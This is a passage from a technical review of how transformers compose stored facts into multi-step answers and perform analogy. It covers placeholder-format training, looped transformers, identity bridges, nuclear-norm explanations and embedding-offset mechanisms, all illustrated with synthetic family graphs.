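If the upper layers lack a fact because training never required it there, different training data might fix the problem without any change to the network. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, October 2026) tested this by training on every atomic fact in two forms, as usual and with a meaningless placeholder token in front. In (placeholder, Burak, has-mother, Aylin), Burak is in the second position, where a composed query has its first relation and where the circuit writes the bridge entity. The relation "has-mother" is third, as it would be in the composed query.

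Their main graph has 200 entities and 20 relations, and every entity has one outgoing arrow for each relation, giving 4,000 atomic facts. Of these, 5% are unused, and there are 12.6 composed facts per atomic fact. The network is again an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer. It eventually reached full accuracy on chains of unused facts with the additional format, but stayed near zero with the original data.

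Three ablations show which parts of the training data matter. In the examples below, Burak's mother is an unused fact and Burak's wife is a used one.

| Removed from training | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Used facts in the placeholder format | (placeholder, Burak, has-wife, Derya) | No success on unused facts |
| Some of the unused facts in the placeholder format | (placeholder, Burak, has-mother, Aylin) | Partial success on unused facts |
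| All composed facts | (Ceren, has-father, has-wife, Derya) | Failure on unseen combinations as well |

Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format connects the unused facts to the used ones, for which the model has learned to compose. The coverage principle makes this more precise. "Placeholder, Burak" and "Ceren, has-father" both give Derya when followed by "has-wife", so they are equivalent. The model has also seen that "placeholder, Burak, has-mother" gives Aylin. Swapping the opening produces Ceren's grandmother. Each ablation removes one of the three examples in this argument, and each does the damage one would expect. (Training examples that map each entity to itself, known as an identity bridge, did not make up for the missing composed facts.)

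The result is strong evidence that a standard transformer can compose unused facts if the training data lead it to store them in the right place. The facts never take part in a chain during training, so the model has to generalise from a written Burak to a computed one. They are arguably not unused in the full sense, though, since training now shows them in the position of a second step.

It is less clear how far the method extends. On a graph as large as Wang and colleagues', accuracy on unused facts rose but had not reached 100% when training ended, and the method failed completely when only some of the unused facts were given the new format. The method also depends on knowing exactly where the second step will occur, which varies from sentence to sentence in ordinary text.

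### Running the same layers twice

The other remedy is to change the network so that the upper layers don't need their own copy of the facts. Wang and colleagues gave layers 5 to 8 the same weights as layers 1 to 4, so anything the model stores for the first step is also available for the second. This model learned to compose unused facts, although much later than it learned unseen combinations.

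*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) studied such recurrent-depth, or looped, transformers in more detail, on a graph of the same size. A four-layer block failed on unused facts when it ran once, as did an ordinary eight-layer transformer, but the block succeeded when it ran twice or more. It took about 7,000 epochs to converge with two passes and about 2,000 with four. The model learned in the same order as before. It fitted the training data at around 100 epochs, then learned unseen combinations, and handled unused facts only once its accuracy on unseen combinations was nearly perfect.

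Looping can also help models solve longer chains than they saw in training. Models trained on chains of up to 12 steps, using up to eight passes, could solve chains of up to 19 steps if they ran for more passes at test time. Too many passes lowered accuracy again, a problem known as overthinking. These results all come from synthetic graphs, and the survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) says this work has not yet established generalisation to reasoning in natural language.

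The size of the block also matters. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that when the two halves of the network shared weights, deeper models did better on chains of two unused facts, while a four-layer model reached only about 10%.

Sharing weights removes the storage problem, but a model can still fail at the second step. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that shared weights across layers and had already grokked the composition of unused facts. The models were then trained on 2,000 new atomic facts, mixed with old atomic facts and old chains. When a new fact was the first step and an old one the second, the models could often answer correctly at once. When the new fact was the second step, they found the right bridge entity but still gave the wrong answer. Fixing this took another long period of training or many more chains that included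 the new facts.

He et al. conclude that grokking does not give a model a new way of reasoning. They compared a model that had grokked with one that reached high accuracy quickly because its training data included chains that used each otherwise unused fact in both the first and second positions. Both models reached the answer through the bridge entity, and they did not differ in how well they used new facts. On this view, the model forms the two-step path early for facts that appear in training chains, and grokking slowly connects the remaining facts to it.

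This finding and Wang and colleagues' observation that the path strengthens during grokking largely describe different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues use "grokking" for the delayed success on unseen combinations, while He and colleagues use it for the even later success on unused facts. One weakness in He and colleagues' evidence is that they identify the path by checking whether the logit lens can recover the bridge entity, which Ye and colleagues showed is often possible long before the model can use that entity.

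High accuracy late in training doesn't prove that a model follows a two-step path. When He and colleagues added chains with the unused facts only in the second position, the accuracy curve looked like grokking, but the bridge entity didn't appear in the middle layers. These models later memorised new facts without learning to compose them.

### A bridge entity in the wrong form

A model can have the right bridge entity and the right fact and still give the wrong answer. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traced this problem to the form in which the bridge entity enters the second pass. The study used two separate graphs, each with 500 entities and the same 50 relation labels, and trained on chains from only one of them. This is like the example of the two families with no composed facts about Aylin's, except that the graphs are not copies of each other. A looped transformer reached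 71.1% on unseen combinations from the graph whose chains were used in training, but only 8.3% on combinations from the other graph.

After the first pass, the model assigned a probability of essentially 1 to the correct bridge entity on both graphs. But the vector at that position had a cosine similarity to the entity's input embedding of only 0.33 on the first graph and 0.27 on the second, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. The model can still predict the entity because the right token only has to score higher than the others, and the rest of the vector can contain almost anything. The second pass of a composed query therefore starts from a noisier version of Burak's embedding than the clean one an atomic query starts from.

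Fu and colleagues tested the explanation on the trained model by blending the vector, between the passes, with the embedding of its most probable token. A 10% share of the embedding raised accuracy on the unused graph from 8.3% to 25.9%, and a share of about half raised it to nearly 100%. This changed no weights, so the model must already have contained everything else it needed. They then built this blending into the architecture of a new model, DiscoLoop, which learned to compose facts from both graphs almost perfectly. It reached about 95% on the unused graph when they wrote the facts as simple English sentences.

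This also makes Kohli and colleagues' success with plain looping more surprising. Zhang and Chen (November 2026) point out in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* that one difference is the number of chains in training. They trained looped models on the same two-graph task, with facts written as short sentences. The table gives the number of composed training facts for each atomic fact that could be part of one.

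| Study of plain looping or weight sharing | Composed facts per usable atomic fact | Unused facts |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 12.6 | Success, after long training |
| Kohli and colleagues | 7.2 | Success |
| Fu and colleagues | 2 | 8.3% |
| Zhang and Chen | 2 | 1.2% or less |

Doubling the last ratio to 4 did not help. The pattern suggests that a looped model learns to handle the noisy form of the bridge entity when it has enough chains, but the studies differ in more than the ratio. The two successful studies left 5% of the facts in a single graph unused, so nearly every entity still took part in some chains. The other two left a whole graph unused, which held half of all the facts. An experiment that varied the ratio and the share of unused facts separately could show which matters more.

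DiscoLoop also failed in Zhang and Chen's experiments, scoring at most 1.2% on unused facts. They attribute this to DiscoLoop feeding back its decoded prediction at every position, including the last, which lets the second pass copy an answer from the first instead of looking anything up. But that doesn't explain why DiscoLoop worked on Fu and colleagues' English sentences, which look much like Zhang and Chen's data. The set-ups also differ in training length and in how strongly the model feeds back its predictions, among other things, and it is unclear which difference accounts for the results.

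Zhang and Chen therefore designed their own looped models, called Baton, which give the second pass the bridge entity as a separate token embedding and prevent the last position from reading its own earlier answer. The best versions reached 98% to 100% accuracy on unused facts. Replacing the embedding with the undecoded vector, rescaled to the same average length, cut that accuracy to about 2%, while accuracy on unseen combinations stayed above 90%. This is a second, independent confirmation that the form of the bridge entity matters, and matters most for unused facts.

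These scores come from models trained to predict only the last token of each sequence, as in the side-by-side experiment and most work on composition. Language models learn to predict every token, so after "Cara's father's" they must predict a relation, such as "mother", rather than Ben. When Zhang and Chen trained on every token, the most robust Baton model reached an average peak of 78% on unused facts and then fell to 49%, with individual runs ending between 14% and 86%. Throughout the decline, the model recalled the atomic facts perfectly and usually still found the right bridge entity. It got worse only at the second step, and only for unused facts.

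The intermediate words in the composed sentences appear to cause the drop in accuracy. Accuracy still fell when Zhang and Chen used ideal probabilities as training targets instead of randomly sampled next words. But when they also stopped training the model to predict the intermediate words, accuracy stayed at 99% to 100% in all six runs. How those words damage the second step is still unknown.

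## Can composition be a special case of analogy?

Many of the models that failed on unused facts had found the right bridge entity but represented it in a form that the second step could not use. Xu and colleagues prove, for a very small network, that adding training examples that map each bridge entity to itself is enough to remove this mismatch. Two-step inference then has the same form as attribute transfer, one of the two kinds of analogy. In that formal sense, composition can be a special case of analogy, though it is less clear that a network trained this way is composing anything.

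### How a shared answer aligns two entities

Attribute transfer needs three training facts. One relation maps two entities, a and a', to b, and a second relation maps a' to c. The test is whether the model predicts that the second relation also maps a to c. In the harbour example, a is Ben, a' is Derya, b is the harbour and c is the dockers' union.

The network in the proofs is a simplified transformer layer. Attention mixes the embeddings of the entity and the relation into one vector $\bar{x}$, in roughly equal parts at the start. A value matrix $V$ transforms this vector, and a linear feature layer compares the result with an output vector $u_k$ for each possible answer $k$. The logit is $z_k = \lambda\, u_k \cdot V\bar{x}$, where $\lambda$ is a fixed scale.

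The proofs assume that all input embeddings are at right angles to one another and have length 1. They also assume layer-wise training. Gradient descent first adjusts attention and $V$, then freezes both and adjusts only the feature layer. Under these assumptions one can follow what a single training example with the correct answer $y$ does to the internal vector $Vt$ of any token $t$:

$$\Delta(Vt) = \eta\lambda\,(\bar{x}\cdot t)\Big(u_y - \sum_k p_k u_k\Big),$$

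where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $k$. Because the embeddings are at right angles, $\bar{x}\cdot t$ is zero unless $t$ occurs in the query. Early in training the probabilities are spread thinly over all answers, so the sum on the right is small and the push points almost exactly along $u_y$. The alignment follows in four steps:

1. "Ben, works-at" has the answer harbour, so it pushes Ben's vector towards $u_{\text{harbour}}$.
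2. "Derya, works-at" has the same answer, so it gives Derya's vector the same push.
3. "Derya, belongs-to" also pushes Derya's vector towards $u_{\text{union}}$. Ben gets no such push.
4. If each works-at fact occurs $\kappa$ times as often as the belongs-to fact, Ben's vector is roughly proportional to $\kappa u_{\text{harbour}}$ and Derya's to $\kappa u_{\text{harbour}} + u_{\text{union}}$.

Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so the cosine similarity between Ben and Derya should be about $\kappa/\sqrt{\kappa^2+1}$. That gives 0.71, 0.95 and 0.98 for $\kappa$ of 1, 3 and 5. Xu and colleagues measured 0.67, 0.92 and 0.94 in their one-layer model, close to these rough estimates.

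The feature layer then has to learn that "Derya, belongs-to" leads to the union, which it does by turning $u_{\text{union}}$ towards Derya's vector. Ben's vector points in nearly the same direction, so the union's logit rises for Ben as well. It exceeds the harbour's logit because the token "belongs-to" raises the logits of all unions and lowers those of all workplaces.

The joint-training theorem shows that if the network trains on all three facts together, with high probability it reaches a point where the training loss is low and every test answer is correct. The proof requires many embedding dimensions, small starting weights, a small learning rate and enough repetition of the shared-answer facts. The repetition seems to be needed only for the proof, since the trained networks also scored 100% with $\kappa = 1$.

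Xu and colleagues also proved a version for deep linear networks, which have many layers but no attention or non-linear units. In these networks, inputs with the same answer become more aligned with each layer. A GPT-2 trained on inputs at right angles to one another showed the same trend.

### When the similarity comes too late

If the network learns the facts in stages, the result depends on their order. A second theorem shows that the transfer still succeeds if the network first learns that Ben and Derya both work at the harbour, and only then that Derya belongs to the union. If it instead learns that Derya works at the harbour only after the other two facts, a third theorem shows that it fits all three facts but does no better than chance on the test.

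Experiments with 100 such groups of entities, where chance is 1%, agree with the theorems. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the cosine similarity between the two entities.

| Order of training | One-layer model | 12-layer GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| All facts together | 100% (0.92) | 100% (0.995) |
| Shared answer first, further property last | 100% (0.97) | 100% (0.80) |
| Second entity's shared answer last | 0% (0.001) | 0.7% (0.43) |

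In the theorems, attention and $V$ stay frozen throughout the last stage, so two entities that are not aligned by then cannot become aligned. The failure also occurred without freezing, both in the GPT-2, which had all its weights trained in both stages, and in a one-layer model with a non-linear feature layer (0.67%).

A better explanation is that the network attaches the union to whatever direction Derya's vector has when it learns about the union. If Derya's vector already points the same way as Ben's, the network attaches the union to both. In the failing order, it attaches the union to Derya's old direction. Training on "Derya, works-at" can later move Derya's vector towards Ben's, but no example in that stage mentions the union or Ben, so nothing attaches the union to Ben's direction.

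This would also explain why the final similarity is an imperfect guide to success. The GPT-2 model reached a similarity of 0.43 in the failing order and transferred almost nothing, while the one-layer model with $\kappa = 1$ reached 0.67 in joint training and transferred everything. That difference in similarity seems too small to explain the difference in transfer unless it also matters when the vectors align.

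Pretrained language models show a weaker version of the same effect. Xu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to build a set of everyday facts, such as "Chair is used for resting", "Sofa is used for resting" and "Sofa is classified as Furniture". They then tested whether fine-tuned models would classify the chair as furniture.

| Model | All facts together | Category last | Similarity last |
|---|---|---|---|
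| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

All three models did worst when the similarity came last, by 20 to 52 percentage points. Their scores in that case, 33% to 53%, are far above the chance-level results on synthetic data, but transfer may explain little of this, because a pretrained model can already classify chairs as furniture. Xu and colleagues report no scores from before fine-tuning, which would show how much of the performance came from pretraining.

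Recency may also contribute to the gap. In the failing order, the models have just trained on sentences about what things are used for or where they are found, which could make them less likely to complete a sentence with a category. Testing the models on the sofa itself, whose category was in the training data, would show how much they had forgotten.

The evidence from internal vectors is weaker here too. In Qwen-3-8B, the similarity of the full vectors did not separate the three orders well. Xu and colleagues then kept only the strongest 20% of the feedforward activations at the relation tokens, and this measure gave the expected ranking (0.38, 0.38 and 0.27). They attribute the first failure to components that all the vectors share. That is plausible, but the result is less convincing than if they had chosen the second measure in advance.

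### Replacing the second entity with the bridge entity

Under the theorems, a' and b can be the same entity. The three facts then become the two steps of a chain plus the identity bridge, a fact that maps the bridge entity to itself.

| | Attribute transfer | Two-step inference |
|---|---|---|
| a leads to b | (Ben, works-at, harbour) | (Cara, has-father, Ben) |
| a' leads to b | (Derya, works-at, harbour) | (Ben, is, Ben) |
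| a' leads to c | (Derya, belongs-to, dockers' union) | (Ben, has-wife, Dora) |
| Query | Ben, belongs-to | Cara, has-wife |
| Expected answer | dockers' union | Dora |

The bridge "Ben is Ben" gives the network information it otherwise lacks, that Ben the input and Ben the answer are the same person. "Cara, has-father" pushes Cara's input vector towards Ben's output vector. Without the bridge, only "Ben, has-wife" pushes Ben's input vector, and it pushes towards Dora's output vector, so Cara's and Ben's input vectors end up nearly at right angles. The bridge pushes Ben's input vector towards Ben's output vector, where Cara's already points, so what the network learns about Ben's wife carries over to Cara.

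The one-layer model scored 100% with the identity bridge and 1.7% without it, while GPT-2 scored 99.7% with it and 0% without it. The similarity between the vectors of a and b was 0.91 in the one-layer model and 0.96 in GPT-2 with the bridge, but below 0.02 in both without it.

On these data, analogy succeeds where composition fails, the reverse of what Minegishi and colleagues found in the side-by-side experiment. After joint training, the same network transfers an attribute perfectly but can't take two steps at all until it gets the extra examples.

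Two differences between the experiments can explain the reversal. Minegishi and colleagues trained on most of the composed facts, while Xu and colleagues trained on none, so every fact in their two-step test is unused. The analogies also differ, because counterparts in two separate domains have no shared answer to align them. Neither ability is therefore harder in itself. Both depend on whether the training data lead the network to align the vectors used in the test.

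The query in the last column of the table has a more serious problem, because it leaves out the first relation. A two-step query with the answer "Dora" should be "Cara, has-father, has-wife", but the test uses "Cara, has-wife" and still counts "Dora" as correct. A network could pass by treating Cara as a near-copy of Ben and assuming that everything true of him is true of her. The omission does no harm in Xu and colleagues' data, because each starting entity has only one relation and the second relation never applies to it. In a real family, the first relation is needed to distinguish a father's mother from a mother's mother.

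### Why gradient descent fills in the missing link

The derivation above follows the vectors step by step. Other work studies which of the many solutions that fit the training facts gradient descent tends towards in the long run. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a task of the same form as attribute transfer. Several people live in Paris, and the model is trained on the fact that some of them speak French, then tested on what the others speak.

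Huang and colleagues compared two versions of a one-layer attention model that can represent exactly the same functions. In one, the matrix that turns inputs into logits is a product of two trainable matrices, as in a real transformer. In the other, it is a single matrix. They trained both versions on 80 people in 20 groups of four, and included the second fact for only one person in each group. Both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with two matrices gave the right answers for the other 60 people.

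In the version with a single matrix, gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the version with a product, it tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. If we think of a matrix as a sum of separate patterns, with the singular values as their strengths, the nuclear norm is the total strength. It is lower when several rows can share a pattern.

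A small table shows the difference. Each row lists how much an input token raises the logits of two possible answers. The 1s come from training facts, including the identity bridge, but the training data do not determine $x$.

| Input | Ben | Dora |
|---|---|---|
| Cara | 1 | $x$ |
| Ben | 1 | 1 |

The Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{3 + x^2}$, which is smallest at $x = 0$. A model that minimises it learns no link between Cara and Dora. For $x \le 1$ the nuclear norm is

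$$\sqrt{4 + (1-x)^2},$$

which is smallest at $x = 1$. With $x = 0$ the matrix needs two patterns, of strengths 1.62 and 0.62, for a total of 2.24. With $x = 1$ both rows are the same, so a single pattern of strength 2 is enough. Filling in the missing link makes the matrix larger entry by entry but simpler as a whole.

Without the identity bridge, the entry for Ben as both input and answer is also unknown. If that entry is $y$, the nuclear norm becomes $\sqrt{4 + (x-y)^2}$ when $xy \le 1$. Every solution with $x = y$ between −1 and 1 is then equally good, including those in which Cara makes Dora less likely.

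Huang and colleagues turned this preference into a guarantee. The margin is the gap between the logit of the correct answer and that of the best wrong one, scaled so that it is at least 1 on the training facts. For a group in which $m_{\text{train}}$ people have both facts in the training data and $m_{\text{test}}$ have only the first, the margin on the test facts is at least

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{m_{\text{train}}/m_{\text{test}}},\; 1\right\}.$$

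With one person in four, this comes to 0.58. In the single-matrix version, the correct answer only ties with the other possible second facts. The bound depends only on the ratio, which helps explain why a few examples can be enough.

The preference for shared patterns does not depend on whether the regularity is true. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models with seven to nine billion parameters on facts about fictitious people. Some facts followed a real regularity between cities and languages, while others followed an invented one, such as a link between a person's country and programming language. The researchers measured how each model ranked the correct answer among ten candidates, with 0 as the best rank. A model that could identify the five candidates of the right type but not choose among them would average 2.

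The average ranks were between 0 and 0.13 for the real regularity. Of the 20 averages for the invented ones, 17 were below 2, so the models usually carried over part of a pattern that had no basis outside the training data. But Qwen-2-7B averaged 4.55 on cities paired with the wrong languages, perhaps because it already knew the right ones.

But the norm argument can't explain the effect of training order, because it treats all the training facts as constraints that apply at the same time, whichever came first. It also describes what training approaches in the limit, while Xu and colleagues' theorems cover a finite number of steps.

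### A direct link from Cara to Dora

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Identity Bridge*, arrived at the same extra training example independently and revised their account in 2026. Their two-step queries include both relations, as in "Cara, has-father, has-wife", and their training data normally contain no composed facts. They explain the effect of the bridge with a model so simple that one can read off how it gets its answers. Each input token contributes a fixed row of logits, and the model adds up the rows:

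$$z(s_1, \dots, s_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} W_{s_t}, \qquad W = E\,P,$$

where $s_1$ to $s_T$ are the tokens, $E$ holds their embeddings and $P$ maps these to logits. Since $W$ is a product, the preference for a low nuclear norm applies.

In the trained model, the relation rows mostly select the type of answer. "Has-father" raises all bridge entities and "has-wife" raises all final answers, so the particular answer has to come from Cara's row. Lin and colleagues prove that with the identity bridge, the solution with the lowest nuclear norm answers every held-out two-step query correctly if there are enough entities. Without the identity bridge, it gets them all wrong. The two relation rows then cancel out, and the model outputs Ben, the bridge entity.

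Their bridge examples contain only the name, so "Ben" alone must produce "Ben" and not "Dora". This requires a larger entry for Ben in the bottom row of the matrix, for instance 2 instead of 1. The nuclear norm is then 2.83 if Cara's entry for Dora is 0, but only 2.5 if it is ½. The link is weaker than before, but it is still enough to put Dora ahead of every other possible wife. (These theorems assume that training finds the best solution. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed, and they rely on the close match between the predicted rows and the ones their model learned.)

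An additive model can't compose in general, because the order of the tokens doesn't change their sum. "Cara, has-father, has-mother" and "Cara, has-mother, has-father" always get the same answer, although the first means her father's mother and the second means her mother's father. When the model succeeds, it has learned a direct link from the subject to the final answer.

A standard GPT-2 is not limited to such links, but it may still rely on them. Lin and colleagues tested this by increasing the branching, the number of first relations per subject. Each first relation leads to a different final answer, while the second relation stays the same. With a branching of 1, Cara has only one possible answer, so a direct link is enough. With a branching of $C$, her row might raise all $C$ answers equally, and picking one would be right only $1/C$ of the time, or 11% for $C = 9$. As the branching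 increased from 1 to 9, the accuracy of GPT-2 and the additive model declined together from nearly 100%.

The 2026 revision also includes an activation-patching test, which works like Wang and colleagues' causal tracing. If a model reaches the answer through the bridge entity, replacing Ben with someone else should affect its output, while the output of a model with a direct link should depend mainly on the subject. Lin and colleagues conclude that the bridge produces a direct shortcut from subject to answer.

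This conclusion is convincing for a branching of 1, because the additive model has no other way to succeed and the first relation carries no information that a more complex model could use. But the conclusion doesn't cover all the results. A GPT-2 with unusually small starting weights exceeded $1/C$, which is hard to do without using the first relation to choose among Cara's possible answers.

In that model, and in one with weight decay, the internal vector for "Cara, has-father" moved close to the vector for Ben. With a branching of 2, the direct link appeared first, and accuracy then rose as this alignment improved. Aligning Ben with the whole phrase "Cara, has-father" is much more like composition than aligning him with Cara alone, because "Cara, has-mother" can then align with someone else.

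Ye and colleagues found a similar alignment in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, where training did include composed facts. The vectors that different facts produced for the same bridge entity even became interchangeable. But their model had already learned the second step from examples.

When trained only on single facts and identity bridges, the additive model learned the direct links for two-step chains but not for three-step chains. For three steps, it also needed training examples of two-step chains. This is another sign that the direct link is not a general rule, because if the identity bridge had taught the model to chain facts, it should have been able to repeat the process.

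Lin and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in pretrained models by fine-tuning them on single facts, such as who wrote a novel or where its author was born. They then used prompts that left out the first relation, such as "the novel was born in the city of". Fine-tuning clearly raised the probability of the author's birthplace when the model could answer the full two-step question, but raised it only slightly when the model could not.

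That fits a direct link from the novel to the city. Alternatively, because novels aren't born, a capable model may take the sentence to be about the author and supply the missing step itself. Explicit identity examples made little difference to these models. Lin and colleagues suggest that pretraining already provides the bridge, since language models get a lot of practice repeating names. Checkpoints of the language model OLMo did repeat the bridge entities reliably.

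The identity bridge failed on a denser graph. In October 2026, Venuto and Venuto added identity examples to the atomic facts of their 20-relation graph and removed all composed facts. The model fitted its training data almost perfectly but scored zero on every kind of two-step query. Venuto and Venuto call the experiment a conceptual adaptation of Lin and colleagues' method rather than an exact reproduction, because the datasets differ in more than size.

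Higher branching doesn't fully explain a score of zero. For any second relation, an entity in this graph has about 20 possible two-step answers, so a direct link that raised all of them equally should still be right about 5% of the time. Unlike in the simpler datasets, every entity also has all 20 relations, so each two-step query also resembles an atomic fact about the starting entity.

In the family, "Cara, has-father, has-mother" should give Ann, but training has firmly linked "Cara" and "has-mother" to Dora. A direct link from Cara to Ann would have to compete with that fact. This competition doesn't arise in the data used by Lin and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, because a starting entity never occurs with the second relation in training. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the branching at 20 but using different relations for the first and second steps.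 If accuracy rose to about 5%, the competing facts would explain the zero accuracy.

The result also doesn't show that identity examples are useless alongside composed facts, because Venuto and Venuto removed the composed facts, and their own method also failed without them.

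## How does a transformer find a counterpart in another domain?

Xu and colleagues showed that, in attribute transfer, a shared answer aligns the two entities' vectors. Counterparts in separate domains, such as Dora and Derya, have no shared answer. Minegishi and colleagues found that counterparts' vectors still align before the model can match them, and propose a mechanism that uses this alignment.

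### A shared shape and a fixed shift

The mechanism has two parts. During training, the vectors of the two domains come to form the same shape, with one domain a shifted copy of the other. The token *f* then supplies the shift. When the model receives "Dora, *f*", attention copies information about Dora to the position of *f*, where the residual stream already contains the vector for *f* itself. The sum lies close to Derya's output vector:

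$$e_{\text{target}} \approx e_{\text{source}} + f.$$

In two-dimensional projections of the entity vectors, the domains share no visible arrangement before training, but their arrangements clearly match after 1,000 steps. Minegishi and colleagues support this with three measurements, which they plot against the probability that the model gives to the correct counterpart.

| Measurement | Formula | Timing |
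|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet energy | $\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$ | Falls substantially before the probability rises |
| Attention from *f* to the source | $a_{f,s}$ | Tends to rise before the probability does |
| Parallelism | $\cos(h'_t - h_s,\; h_f)$ | Rises together with the probability |

Here $h_i$ is the input embedding of entity $i$, $h'_t$ is the output vector of the target, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are counterparts and 0 otherwise. The Dirichlet energy is therefore the sum of squared distances between counterparts. The parallelism is 1 if the step from source to target points in the same direction as *f*.

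### Why one correspondence fixes all the others

Suppose the model also stores its atomic facts by addition, and suppose for now that each entity has only one vector. If (a, r, b) holds in one domain and (a', r, b') in the other, then

$$a + r \approx b, \qquad a' + r \approx b'.$$

Subtracting the first from the second removes the relation and leaves

$$a' - a \approx b' - b.$$

So two linked entities have the same offset to their counterparts. The same argument applies to every arrow, which means that all entities in a connected graph share one offset. A single correspondence fact is then enough to determine that offset, and with it all the other counterparts.

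The two families fit this scheme exactly with vectors of two numbers.

| Ann's family | Vector | Aylin's family | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | (0, 0) | Ceren | (5, 0) |
| Ben | (0, 1) | Burak | (5, 1) |
| Dora | (1, 1) | Derya | (6, 1) |
| Ann | (1, 2) | Aylin | (6, 2) |

The relations are has-father = (0, 1), has-mother = (1, 1), has-wife = (1, 0), has-husband = (−1, 0) and has-son = (−1, −1), and all twelve atomic facts hold with these values. The fact (Ann, *f*, Aylin) gives *f* = (6, 2) − (1, 2) = (5, 0). Dora's counterpart is then (1, 1) + (5, 0) = (6, 1), which is Derya.

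But composition is just as automatic. Cara's grandmother is (0, 0) + (0, 1) + (1, 1) = (1, 2), which is Ann. Adding the same two vectors to Ceren's gives Aylin, even if the training data contain no composed facts. The order of the relations makes no difference, as in Lin and colleagues' additive model. If both abilities follow from the atomic facts by addition, addition can't explain why one of them comes late.

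Separate input and output vectors don't restore the gap. An atomic fact then means $h_a + h_r \approx h'_b$, and chaining two of them gives

$$h_a + h_{r_1} + h_{r_2} \approx h'_c + (h'_b - h_b).$$

For this to equal $h'_c$, the bridge entity's output vector has to match its input vector. The requirement for analogy is slightly weaker, because one vector for *f* works for every source as long as the difference $h'_a - h_a$ is the same for all entities, even if it isn't zero. So under the additive model, analogy is, if anything, easier than composition.

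In this model, composed training facts should even help with analogy, because they push each bridge entity's two vectors together. Minegishi and colleagues saw little effect on analogy when they withheld composed facts, but that is weak evidence against the prediction, because every entity is the bridge in 72 chains and withholding nine in ten would still leave about seven per entity. Removing all composed facts would be a better test.

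The derivation also assumes more than training requires. The target only has to score higher than the other tokens, so $h_a + h_r$ does not have to equal its vector. In the default world, the label alone nearly always narrows the answer to two entities, and the source only has to indicate the domain. A network could therefore answer almost every atomic question while giving all ten entities of a domain the same input vector. It could not find counterparts, because its input would be the same for every source in the domain. The nine training correspondences require it to distinguish nine sources, but no training correspondence does this for the tenth. The atomic facts therefore permit the aligned solution without requiring it, and something else has to explain why training finds it.

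### Limits of the three measurements

Counterparts can have a constant offset without being close together, and vice versa. In the family example the offset is constant, yet each pair contributes 25 to the energy, for a total of 100 if we count each pair once. Every person is further from their counterpart than from anyone in their own family. If the four counterparts instead lay a tiny distance away in four different directions, the energy would be close to zero, but no single vector would serve as *f*.

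A lemma about word embeddings makes the same point. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) lists the conditions under which one offset connects all the pairs in a set. One condition is that the two words in every pair must be the same distance apart, whatever that distance is.

The energy can't fall to zero either if the model still gets its facts right. If Cara and Ceren had identical input vectors, the model would have to give them both the same father. The energy is also zero if every entity collapses onto a single point. Graph network researchers call this over-smoothing, and *Graph Partner Neural Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs* (2021) treats low Dirichlet energy as a sign of it.

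Minegishi and colleagues took the energy measure from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, who studied how language models arrange the nodes of a ring or a grid and proved that vectors which minimise the energy reproduce the graph's layout in their main directions of variation, provided the vectors are not degenerate. The layout depends on which links are included in the sum, so low energy over the links of a ring means a ring-like arrangement. Minegishi and colleagues include only the links between counterparts, so their energy does not measure how the entities within a domain are arranged. Nine of the ten links in the default world are also training facts, so the total could fall while the held-out pair stays far apart. A separate curve for that pair would show whether it moves closer together.

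Doubling every vector quadruples the energy, so scale matters as well. Minegishi and colleagues note that vectors keep growing after accuracy has levelled off, which can raise the energy slightly. Growth can't produce the fall in energy that precedes analogy, so this problem doesn't affect the main finding. Dividing the energy by the average squared distance between all entities would remove the effect of scale.

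The attention result is less informative than it looks. The default model has one layer, so information about the source can reach the position of *f* only through attention. A network that memorised the nine training correspondences one by one would also need attention.

Parallelism is direct evidence about the offset but ignores its length. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) distinguishes theories in which analogies form parallelograms from those in which they form only parallel lines, and a cosine tests only for parallel lines. The cosine can also be high for the wrong entity. In the family example, the step from Dora to Derya has a cosine of 1 with *f*, but so does the step from Dora to Burak, and the steps to Aylin and Ceren reach 0.98 and 0.97. A vector that merely points towards the second domain would therefore score well. The natural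 control is to compute the same cosine with the counterparts shuffled.

A further analysis supports the idea that *f* changes an entity's domain but not its role. Minegishi and colleagues trained a probe, a matrix $W$ that predicts from the score $e_i^{\top} W e_j$ whether two entities stand in a given relation, and it was right 81.1% of the time. Over training, a ratio measuring the interaction between this matrix and *f* fell from 0.624 to 0.108, so moving along *f* came to have little effect on the relations. This evidence is again correlational, and Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence about the mechanism is too.

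### Alignment that fades or never forms

The best evidence that alignment and analogy are linked comes from a run in which the model lost both. With 1,000 relation labels instead of 10,000, the model learned to find counterparts, but the probability of the correct answer then gradually declined as training continued. The Dirichlet energy rose again at the same time. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can't have caused the decline because it was set to zero. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that fitting the training data ever more tightly disrupts the alignment. They compare this to in-context learning, where a circuit can emerge and later be replaced by a competing one.

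The two curves move together in both directions, which supports a link between them, because many unrelated quantities improve during training but few then get worse at the same time. However, the growth of the vectors is a concern here, since it pushes the energy in the direction observed. The explanation is also incomplete, because the aligned solution already fits the training facts and it is unclear why training moves the network away from it.

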